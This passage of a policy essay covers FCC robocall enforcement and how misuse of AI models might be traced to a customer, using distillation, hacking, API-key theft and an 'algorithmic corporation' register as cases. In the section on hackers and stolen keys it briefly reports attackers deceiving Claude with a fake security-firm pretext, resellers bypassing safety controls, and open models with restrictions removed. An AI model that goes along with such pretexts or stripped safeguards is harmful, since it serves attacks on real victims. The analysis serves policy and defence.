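|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Ordered them | $6 million fine, which he says he will not pay; acquitted of all 22 criminal charges; $22,500 awarded to three voters; permanent injunction against similar calls |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed them | Court-approved settlement requiring a compliance plan |
| Lingo | Put 3,978 of them on the network | $1 million civil penalty, agreed in a settlement; new customer checks and regular reports to the FCC |

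The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the agency had verified, and settled for $1 million. Michalsons reports that Lingo could pay in four instalments over a year. The settlement with Voice Broadcasting and Life bars them from intimidating voters, and the League of Women Voters' announcement, *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*, mentions no payment. Lingo, the company with the most to lose from being disconnected, is therefore the only party in the case that has publicly agreed to pay a large sum.

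### A licence to connect

The FCC can disconnect a carrier by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because other carriers may accept calls only from companies listed there. Every carrier must file a certificate in the database stating who it is, whether it signs its calls and what it does to stop illegal ones. A listing works like a licence, although the FCC has granted one to almost anyone who fills in the form.

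In January 2024 the FCC asked carriers to file more information by 26 February. More than 2,000 missed the deadline. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 of them to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database, and it began removing carriers eight months later.

| Date | Carriers removed | Ground for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 185 | Deficient filings; all had also appeared in at least one traceback |
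| 25 August 2025 | Over 1,200 | Deficient filings |
| 2026, after an initial decision in February | Belthrough | Failure to cooperate over suspected illegal calls |
| 2 September 2026 | 14 | Deficient filings that they did not correct |

The FCC's removal of over 1,200 companies in one day may have reduced robocalls less than the number suggests. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the companies lost their listings because their paperwork was incomplete. The FCC also noted in its order that they had carried suspected illegal calls and that many had ignored traceback requests, but it did not rely on this. Some may have been nearly dormant by then, since a carrier with a busy network has a strong reason to answer a letter that threatens to close it. Counting the calls each company carried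 in the month before removal would measure the effect better than counting companies.

The Belthrough case shows how long the FCC takes when it acts on the calls themselves. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough*, the FCC notified the company of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025 and issued an initial decision in February 2026. Belthrough gave no meaningful response, reported no investigation and kept carrying calls that impersonated banks, internet companies and border officials. In its final order, the FCC told the carriers directly downstream to block Belthrough's traffic within 30 days. It also removed Belthrough from the database, which gave all carriers only two business days to stop taking its calls directly.

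The FCC's ground for removing Belthrough is worth copying. Belthrough had certified, under penalty of perjury, that it would help the FCC investigate illegal robocalls. Its failure to help made that certification false, so the FCC did not have to prove who had made the calls or what Belthrough's managers knew about them.

New filing rules took effect in early 2026. Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline* reports that carriers must now renew their certificates by 1 March each year. The starting penalty is $10,000 for false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days of a change, and both can grow daily until the problem is fixed. The FCC also adopted a $100 filing fee, which had not taken effect when the firm wrote. Once it does, the FCC can hold up filings from companies that already owe it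 money. That would put some pressure on companies to pay their fines, but only if they file again under the same identity.

A company removed from the database can return only if two of the FCC's bureaus approve, as the FCC (2025) announced with the August removals. This rules out the easiest way back, correcting the form and resubmitting it. But the condition applies only to the company that was removed, so its owner can form a new company that isn't subject to it.

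### Carriers that came back under new names

In May 2023 the FCC ordered American carriers to block One Eye, the first time it had used that power. By August it had written to another carrier, One Owl Telecom, about suspected illegal calls. The FCC described One Owl as at least the third name for a set of closely related operations, after Illum Telecommunication and One Eye. It linked them through shared staff, customers and IP addresses.

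These signs differ in how hard they are to remove. A carrier can change its name easily and move to new internet addresses with some work, but giving up its customers would defeat the purpose of starting again. One shared sign proves little, because two unrelated carriers may rent space on the same computers, and a call centre may buy from several carriers at once. When the same people serve the same callers from the same addresses, that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

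Other operations have used several names at once. The FCC cites a 2021 order against the telemarketers John Spiller and Jakob Mears that also covered seven companies, including Rising Eagle Capital Group and Rising Phoenix Group. A 2023 order lists ten companies behind a scheme that sold car warranties, including Sumco Panama, Virtual Telecom, Fugle Telecom and Mobi Telecom. Two of the scheme's central figures had already been banned from telemarketing for life. An operation with ten companies can lose one and continue through the other nine without waiting to register a replacement.

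Honest companies also change names, which makes automatic matching unreliable. Lingo used to be called Matrix Telecom. One of its filings listed nine other trade names, and a later one listed seven. On 26 February 2024, 20 days after the FCC's letter, Lingo deleted its entry in the database and its parent company filed one that named Lingo. This was not necessarily evasive, since the parent disclosed the connection, but a system that compared only filers' names would have recorded one company leaving and a different one joining.

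In July 2026 the FCC proposed changes to the Robocall Mitigation Database, saying its rules had to stay ahead of bad actors' ability to "enter (or re-enter)" it. *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists the main changes: more companies would have to file, filings would contain more information, and the FCC would screen newcomers. In a separate proposal that spring, the FCC set out "know-your-upstream-provider" duties, which would require each carrier to check more closely the company handing it calls.

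In November 2026, 49 attorneys general supported the July proposal. Dan Rayfield of Oregon complained that it is too easy for a shady phone company to come back "after getting kicked out" (Nguyen, *Tired of Robocalls?*, 2026). The attorneys general also asked the FCC to check each filing before listing the company, and to require carriers to disclose related entities, show that they are solvent and certify that they will answer tracebacks within 24 hours (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026).

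The attorneys general also want the FCC to publish the old filings of companies it has removed. This may be the cheapest of their requests and one of the most useful against phoenix companies. A carrier could compare a prospective customer's address, managers and telephone numbers with those of companies that had lost their listings. Carriers now have much less to check against. But an innocent person who once worked for a removed company would appear in the same records, so a match should lead to questions, not automatic refusal.

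Better information will not help much if nobody acts on it quickly. In August 2025 a task force of state attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 carriers that it said were ignoring basic FCC requirements. More than 14 months later, in late October 2026, the FCC ordered six of those companies to fix their problems. One Owl came to the FCC's attention within three months of the order against One Eye. Owners can stay in business indefinitely if they can replace a company faster than regulators can remove it.

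### Whether there were fewer calls

The car-warranty scheme provides the best evidence for cutting off carriers. In July 2022 the FCC named eight carriers it believed were carrying the calls and allowed other carriers to block their traffic. Two weeks later it made blocking compulsory. The FCC has since said that such calls fell by 99 per cent, citing figures from RoboKiller, which sells a call-blocking app.

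The order probably caused much of the fall, given its timing. It also applied to all eight companies at once, so the operators could not move their calls from one to another. But Ohio's attorney general sued people behind the scheme in the same month, and the threat of a trial may also have contributed. The figure also covers only one type of call, and someone with a dialler and a list of numbers can switch from selling warranties to selling health insurance.

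Broader counts of robocalls are less encouraging. YouMail, another maker of call-blocking software, uses the calls its users receive to estimate the total number of robocalls to American phones.

| Year | Estimated robocalls in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 50.5 billion |
| 2022 | 50.3 billion |
| 2023 | 55.0 billion |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |

The robocall total was higher in 2023 than in either of the two previous years, so if warranty calls nearly vanished in mid-2022, other calls replaced them. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders and payment notices, so illegal calls may have fallen while the total rose. YouMail's users may also differ from other people, since those who install a call-blocking app have probably been receiving a lot of calls.

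By contrast, complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell from about 5 million in its 2021 financial year to about 2 million in 2024. Enforcement may have reduced the most annoying calls, but people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or stopped believing that a complaint will achieve anything. CyberScoop reported in September 2026 that, according to FCC officials, robocalls were still consumers' most common complaint to the agency.

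These annual figures end before the mass removals of August 2025, so they cannot show whether the removals worked. They suggest that the FCC can stop a particular scheme by blocking every carrier the scheme uses, but they do not indicate that it had reduced robocalls overall by 2024. This is a reason for an AI rule to measure misuse by type. Otherwise, a provider that cut off one group of fraudsters might see no change in its totals and conclude that the effort had failed, or might see one kind of fraud disappear and miss the kind that replaced it.

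### Why disconnection did better than fines

A fine depends on finding the caller, proving the case and collecting the money. An order to block a carrier goes to other carriers, which have known addresses, continuing businesses and listings of their own to protect. They can comply without knowing who is behind the calls, and the order works even if the blocked company has no assets and its director has disappeared.

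The FCC also has much less to prove when it removes a carrier from the database than when it fines a caller. To fine Kramer, it had to show that he knew the caller ID was misleading and meant to defraud or cause harm, which was unusually easy because he had explained himself at length in interviews and emails. To remove the 14 carriers in September 2026, the FCC (2026) only had to show that it had asked for corrections and not received them. Staying silent can help an evasive company in a lawsuit, where the other side has to find the evidence, but under the database rules a company can lose its listing simply for not responding.

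The difference in speed is just as large. Lingo had 48 hours to act before others could block it, while Kramer's fine came eight months after the primary. Even the FCC's fast measures were too late for voters who heard the message on Sunday evening and had to decide by Tuesday. The check Lingo skipped before signing the calls would have been more useful against such a brief harm.

Disconnection can also harm legitimate customers. A carrier may serve a fraudster and several hundred dentists, and all of them lose service when the carrier loses its listing. The attorneys general propose requiring a carrier facing removal to tell its customers, which would give the dentists time to move but would also give the fraudster time. Small carriers have a fair complaint too, since a firm that misunderstands a form can suffer the same penalty as one that knowingly carries fraud. The eight months between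 warning and removal in 2025 addressed much of that complaint, but also left the worst companies connected for just as long. The FCC had traceback records for the 185 companies it removed first, so it could have given them a few weeks to answer and the rest several months.

The threat of removal works only if a listing is hard to replace. Lingo had years of customers and contracts to lose, and it answered within a day. Belthrough behaved as if its listing was worth very little, which may be true for a company that can start again by filing a short form under a new name. The bar on refiling should therefore apply to the people who owned and ran the removed company, and to any other company they own or run, until the FCC has approved their return.

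## Tracing AI misuse to a customer

Investigators can trace a telephone call because each carrier on the route knows which company passed it the call. An AI model's output has no such record. If a baker receives a false invoice in her flour supplier's name, neither she nor the police can tell from the page which model wrote it. Only the model's provider can connect the text to an account, and only if someone asks the right provider.

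### From a harmful output to a person

Attribution links the output to an account, the account to an organisation, and the organisation to a human being. Different people hold the evidence for each link.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it | Why it often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output to account | Logs of requests and answers; hidden marks in images or audio; the victim's copy | The provider, the victim, the website or carrier that delivered the output | Nobody knows which provider to ask, or the provider has deleted its logs |
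| Account to organisation | Sign-up details, payment records, IP addresses, timing of requests | The provider, its payment company, cloud platforms, other AI companies | The account is stolen or belongs to a reseller |
| Organisation to human being | Ownership filings, bank records, emails, testimony | Registries, banks and the people involved; often only a court or public authority can obtain it | The name on file is a nominee's |

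Investigators can sometimes identify the software that produced an audio clip. In January 2024 the voice-security company Pindrop analysed the fake Biden message and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced it. Text is harder to trace, because many models could have written a short invoice and Dunn can change the wording before sending it. If the victim finds the right provider, that provider can search any logs it still has for the invoice. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but leaves more private conversations for thieves to steal. A provider could instead store a hash of each output, a short code computed from the text. This would confirm an exact match without storing the text itself, but the match would fail if a single word had been changed.

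A verified company name at sign-up helps mainly with the middle step, tracing an account to an organisation. In an invented example, investigators start with 100 harmful outputs and trace 80 to an account, 48 of those to an organisation and 24 of those to a person. A new rule requires a verified company name for every account, which raises the number traced to an organisation from 48 to 72. If the additional 24 outputs all lead to shell companies whose nominees say nothing, the number traced to a person stays at 24. A regulator that counted only named companies could wrongly conclude that the rule was a great success.

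### The 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. Developers often lawfully distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic alleges that these companies breached its terms and regional restrictions by distilling Claude.

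| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised requests, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

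The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. A business customer could easily send that many for ordinary reasons. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. Variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic says that the laboratories evaded its ban on Chinese-owned customers through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' work. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. The operators were doing the same thing as the owner of a phoenix company, but they didn't have to register a company.

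Verifying a company name for each account would have made a network of this size more expensive. Under a limit like OpenAI's, anyone opening 20,000 business accounts within 90 days would need 20,000 identity documents. Paying each willing holder a hypothetical $50 would cost $1 million, and every holder would be a possible witness. But the names would have belonged to people the proxy service recruited, so they would not have led directly to the laboratories. The network could also have switched to personal accounts if the rule covered only businesses. Some of its accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic also depended on how well those companies checked their customers.

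Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes fraudsters used most often. Somebody can falsely claim any of these statuses, much as a commercial fundraiser can borrow a charity's name.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because the three companies compete with it and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. It expresses high confidence in its conclusions and says that other companies saw the same behaviour in some cases, but it has not published the underlying metadata. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of publication. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions too.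 This supports the accusation against DeepSeek but adds little to the case against the other two.

Even if Anthropic is right about all three, its methods might not expose Dunn. They worked partly because the suspects were well-known companies whose staff have public profiles and whose products come out on announced dates, and Larkmoor has no such staff or products.

The MiniMax case also shows how quickly a customer can change how it uses a provider's models. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that reviews its customers once a year cannot catch such a change in time, so it has to compare accounts continuously.

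### Hackers and propagandists

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks. In a June 2025 case, it banned accounts that had produced large numbers of short comments about Philippine politics for TikTok and Facebook, and attributed them to a marketing company in the Philippines. A verified company name would have been very useful because the deployer was a real business with a reputation and an address. The name would not have identified the client, if there was one, so OpenAI would still have needed to ask whom the company was working for.

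Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Someone like this can work from a personal account. A rule that verified only companies would miss them, and might encourage criminals who now sign up through companies to use personal accounts instead.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in each operation. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. According to Anthropic, the attackers had told Claude it was working for a genuine cybersecurity firm on defensive tests.

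The provider could have checked that story by asking for proof of the clients' permission before allowing this kind of work. A real security firm needs that permission before it attacks a client's network, so the attackers would have had to forge the proof or give up. Verifying the company's name would have been a much weaker obstacle, since a state can register a company with "security" in its name as easily as anyone else.

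These reports cover only part of the misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic can see only how people use its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and naturally prefer the ones they solved, so the reports don't show how often attribution fails.

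### Stolen keys and resold access

Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a code that works like a password and shows the provider which account to charge. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls these keys a primary target of state-sponsored thieves because each key gives lasting and often broad access.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its AI services. It alleged that they had collected customers' credentials, some of them exposed on public websites, and used them to get into the accounts. They then allegedly bypassed the safety controls and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

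Stricter checks at sign-up would not have helped in this case, because the account holders were genuine businesses that had given their real names and were themselves victims of the theft. Microsoft made progress by obtaining a court order to seize a website that the group relied on. When the court papers became public, suspected members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. A provider's customer records would never contain this kind of evidence. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

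Providers can reduce this kind of theft by issuing keys that expire quickly or work only from the customer's own systems. A rule could also require them to pause a key and warn the customer when the key's use suddenly changes. Customers who report a theft promptly should not have the thief's misuse held against them. Dunn would claim that somebody had stolen Larkmoor's key, but the provider could test that claim by checking whether Larkmoor reported the theft before the first complaint arrived and whether the disputed use differed from earlier use.

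Stolen and fraudulent accounts both supply a market in resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November 2026 of a sharp increase since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC said costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software was designed for authorised security testing, and the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses.

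The NCSC also called these attacks noisy, meaning victims can detect them fairly easily. But a victim sees only the computers the attack came from, and the model provider sees only requests from a reseller's account. To identify the attacker, someone has to match the two sets of records by time and content, then get the reseller to name its customer. Telephone carriers already have to answer such requests within 24 hours. AI providers could accept the same deadline and impose it on resellers by contract.

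Lawful resellers can make the matching easier without handing over their customer lists. OpenAI, for example, lets a business tag each request with a stable, scrambled identifier for the end user behind it. If one user misbehaves, OpenAI can single out that user, and the business can look up the name. This works only if the business is honest, because an illegal reseller can make up the identifiers. A provider should ask resellers for the records behind a sample of identifiers, and cut off any reseller that cannot produce them.

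### Models that have no customers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is no account to close or log to search. Even if investigators could prove which model wrote Dunn's invoices, they would only narrow the search to everyone who had downloaded it.

Other people can also remove the developer's safety measures from a published model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a version of an open OpenAI model from which outsiders had removed most of the restrictions.

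Customer checks still have some use. Cloud providers can identify people who rent the hardware for a large model, and some misuse depends on a particular hosted model. A laboratory that wants to copy Claude's skills has to use Claude, so Anthropic's checks matter however many open models there are. But almost any recent model can write a false invoice. For that kind of fraud, the bank that receives the victims' money and the carrier that connects the calls may be better able than any AI company to identify the culprit.

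A drafter should therefore consider, for each kind of misuse, how much worse the offender would do with an open model. If it would make very little difference, a strict identity check will burden honest customers while the offender downloads an open model instead.

### Deployers in incident records

Public databases of AI incidents are one possible source of evidence on how often the deployer remains unknown. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It used two language models to identify the organisations that had provided and deployed each system, following the definitions in the EU's AI Act.

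The two models agreed less often about deployers than about providers. Over three runs, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers but between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. The deployer scores still indicate substantial agreement, but the gap suggests that news reports, on which these databases largely depend, are clearer about who made a system than about who was using it.

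The definition of a deployer also affects the count. Allmendinger and colleagues look for organisations and exclude people who use AI privately. For one incident, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its system as deployers, but the study set aside the databases' own labels. A researcher who counts hackers as deployers could record an unknown deployer where another records a known one.

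Only 1,901 of the incidents had a provider or deployer with American securities filings from both before and after the event. Many well-known organisations do not file in the United States, so the other 7,100 incidents did not necessarily have unknown deployers. The study also found that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents. Most of the record therefore depends on outsiders noticing the harm, and a fraud that looks like the work of a human may never enter an AI database.

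Incident forms could have separate fields for whether and when investigators identified the account, the organisation and the person. Researchers could then see at which of these three steps attribution usually stops, which they cannot learn from a single box marked "deployer".

### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make misuse harder to trace to a customer. One agent can start several others, pass work to a different company's model and shut down before anyone notices a problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents pass instructions and credentials to one another through chains that people rarely verify.

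*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information, including whom to contact if the system malfunctions. It argues that identifiers are most worthwhile where an AI system could have large effects, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

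An identifier could greatly shorten the first step. If the baker's telephone company received one with the cloned-voice call, nobody would have to guess which provider to ask. But people who plan a fraud will leave the identifier out if they can. Businesses could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but only when they know they are dealing with an agent, and a caller who sounds exactly like the flour supplier would seem to be a person who needs no identifier.

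The identifier also has to lead to a human being. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every AI system to one or more "identified legal persons". But a company is a legal person, so unless the register also requires a human being's name, it could accurately list Larkmoor as the responsible party.

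### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* avoids this problem by proposing the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable people must own. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law currently treats AI systems as objects wherever their status has been decided, so it generally traces the harm they do to a person. An A-corp would be a separate legal entity between the AI system and that person.

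The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI system that manages the A-corp. The manager could then issue more limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. In one of the article's examples, one system may inspect a home's network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A national register would hold the matching public keys, so a bank or shop could check within milliseconds whether an AI system had the right permission. If something went wrong, investigators would follow the token back to the main key, then to the A-corp and its owner.

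Arbel and colleagues also aim to influence the AI systems directly. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If it can hold them only through an A-corp, and a court can take them away, the system has reason to obey the law and to keep other systems that might break it from gaining control. This may work for an A-corp with substantial assets, but it gives no protection against one whose owner keeps almost nothing in it.

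The article favours limited liability for A-corp owners, partly to encourage people to use the form. It also argues that making owners pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented would not deter anything. Owners would still risk what they had put into the A-corp, and courts could hold them personally liable in cases of fraud, inadequate capital or direct instructions to do wrong. Arbel and colleagues say they are "not dogmatists" about this and would accept wider veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners should bear more of the cost.

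The argument about deterrence overlooks that an owner who cannot prevent a particular accident can still decide how many agents to run, and may run fewer if they have to pay for the accidents. Otherwise, the people who bear the cost are often strangers who never agreed to deal with an A-corp.

Those strangers are also one reason Arbel and colleagues think the law must eventually make A-corps compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its registration first. They give three other reasons: an AI system may lie about its identity, both sides of an illegal deal may prefer secrecy, and a business may choose not to ask questions that could lose it a sale. They propose requiring AI agents to act through a registered A-corp when taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses and platforms to check that they do. Businesses and platforms that didn't check could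 share liability for the harm. A milder version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

### If the registered owner is a nominee

Dunn could register the acquaintance as the owner of an A-corp. The keys would be genuine and the tokens valid, and the register would confirm every transaction. Investigators would reach the acquaintance almost immediately, but they would be no closer to Dunn than they are with Larkmoor. The proposed penalties for presenting fraudulent credentials would not obviously apply, because the credentials would be real. Cryptography can prove that a key belongs to an A-corp, but it can't prove that the registered owner chose the A-corp's goals or kept its profits.

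*How to Count AIs* cites the ownership provisions of the Corporate Transparency Act for the requirement that owners be identifiable people. The Treasury has since permanently exempted every American company from those provisions, so an A-corp register would need its own ownership rule and someone to enforce it.

The article argues that the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would probably discourage people from creating huge numbers of them, and notes that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T wants its customers to recognise it, whereas a fraudster gains from looking like a different company every week. The operators of the proxy network that Anthropic described found it worthwhile to run 20,000 accounts. A legislature could make it harder to create many A-corps by setting a minimum amount of capital for each one and limiting how many one person may own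 without further checks.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem for A-corps than for ordinary accounts. Under the proposal, anything done with an A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp cannot argue that the AI system exceeded its authority. This rule gives owners a strong reason to guard their keys, but taken literally, it also means an honest owner could lose the A-corp's assets because of a thief's fraud. A drafter should at least excuse owners who took reasonable care and reported the theft promptly.

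Most measures that would help against nominees have little to do with AI. The register could ask who supplied the A-corp's money, who receives its profits and who instructs the AI system that manages it. It could also require people to sign their instructions with a key tied to their verified identity. Dunn could borrow the acquaintance's phone to sign, but would need the acquaintance's help every week, and the acquaintance would learn more about the fraud each time.

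The law could also make limited liability depend on an honest entry in the register, so that a hidden owner and a knowing nominee would both be personally liable for the A-corp's debts. Dunn, who expects never to be found, might ignore that threat. But the acquaintance's name and address are already in the register, so the acquaintance may decide that the fee is too small for the risk.

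## Making someone pay when the company is empty

Suppose the acquaintance talks and investigators trace Larkmoor to Dunn. The baker and the other victims still have to collect their money. Larkmoor's bank account is empty, and Dunn may have spent the money or put it in somebody else's name. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mainly in industrial accidents, and their work explains why a large fine may not deter a small company.

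### What $10,000 can deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can lose more than they own. An actor with $10,000 who may cause $1 million of harm will treat a $1 million judgment the same as a $10,000 one.

Suppose an actor has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm, and would lose only $10,000 if the harm occurred. A precaution costing $5,000 worth of effort would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $80,000 of expected harm (8 per cent of $1 million). But it saves the actor only $800 (8 per cent of $10,000), so an actor who cares only about its own costs will not take it.

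The result also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the actor pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. The table shows the actor's average cost, including the effort.

| Actor's assets | Without the precaution | With it, under strict liability | With it, under negligence | Does the actor take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
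| $10,000 | $1,000 | $5,200 | $5,000 | No |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,200 | $5,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

Negligence works better for the actor with $60,000 because taking care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes the actor less likely to have to pay. Neither rule works for the actor with $10,000. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison between the two rules changes if care requires money rather than effort, because money spent on care is no longer available for a victim to claim.

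People with few assets also have too strong an incentive to take up dangerous activities. The actor with $10,000 will go ahead for any gain above $1,000, although the activity costs society $25,000 on average even when the actor is careful.

The same limit applies to fraud, although Shavell's model is about accidents and Dunn is not deciding how careful to be. Dunn can set the limit close to zero by keeping Larkmoor's account empty. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. Larkmoor helps Dunn to be both. An identification rule that doubled the chance of a successful claim from 20 to 40 per cent would raise the expected penalty for someone with $10,000 from $2,000 to $4,000, still very little compared with $1 million of harm.

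### Whether firms empty themselves on purpose

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that any business could leave its victims nothing to collect. It can pledge all its property to a lender, who then ranks ahead of the victims, much as Aron Salomon did with his debentures. It can put its valuable property in one company and its dangerous work in another, which rents what it needs from the first. It can also sell its future income to a separate entity or keep its wealth abroad. LoPucki expected computers to make these arrangements cheaper, and liability to decline as more firms adopted them.

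James White replied in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998) that most firms do not behave this way. He examined the accounts of public companies and found no sign of the growth in secured debt that LoPucki's theory predicts. Large companies have other reasons to stay solvent, because suppliers and customers want to deal with a business that can keep its promises. White's evidence is good for such companies but has little bearing on Larkmoor, which publishes no accounts and does not need a good reputation.

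*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, examined whether liability for workplace hazards leads to more small firms. Diseases caused by work with dangerous substances can take decades to appear, so a small company may be gone before its workers can sue. The study compared how the number of small firms changed between 1967 and 1980 in American industries with different levels of exposure to such hazards. It estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 per cent.

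That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and anything else that favoured small firms in those industries during the 1970s would produce the same pattern. The study also counted firms without observing why anyone had formed them, and a large company may hire a small specialist because the specialist does the work better.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) draws a cleaner comparison from a Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The Court held that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The parent has to pay only if a court pierces the corporate veil or finds that the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Some federal appeals courts had previously made parents pay more readily, so the ruling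 gave parents new protection in those parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent where parents gained protection. Production did not explain the increase, which apparently happened because subsidiaries spent less on pollution control.

This is the best evidence that limited liability changes behaviour, though plants report their own emissions and the result depends on classifying the earlier court decisions correctly. The effect is modest, but it was measured in working factories, which were restrained by managers, regulators and neighbours in ways that a company formed to commit fraud is not.

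### Fines that nobody collects

Robocall enforcement has left an unusually clear record of what happens when an agency fines people who cannot or will not pay.

| Agency and period | Imposed or sought | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2015 to March 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 |
| FTC, 2004 to March 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million | Nothing |

By 2019, the FCC had collected about three cents for every $1,000 it had fined robocallers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Fox News republished as *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*. The latest official figures, for 2024, are in the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Steve Kramer's fine was the only one that year under the main robocall statute, and neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected anything under that statute. The total excludes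 Lingo's $1 million settlement, which concerned the separate rules on signing calls.

The FCC cannot sue to collect a fine. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the defendants or has more urgent work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In one of the two, a court ordered an Idaho man to pay $9.9 million in March 2024. The Research Service describes this money as "recovered", but the Justice Department announced only the order, and the FCC reported no collections that year, which suggests that he had not paid.

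In 2025 the appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC could impose such fines. The Constitution's Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court had stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint used that decision to challenge fines ranging from $12 million to $80 million for mishandling customers' location data. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, and two others upheld the rest.

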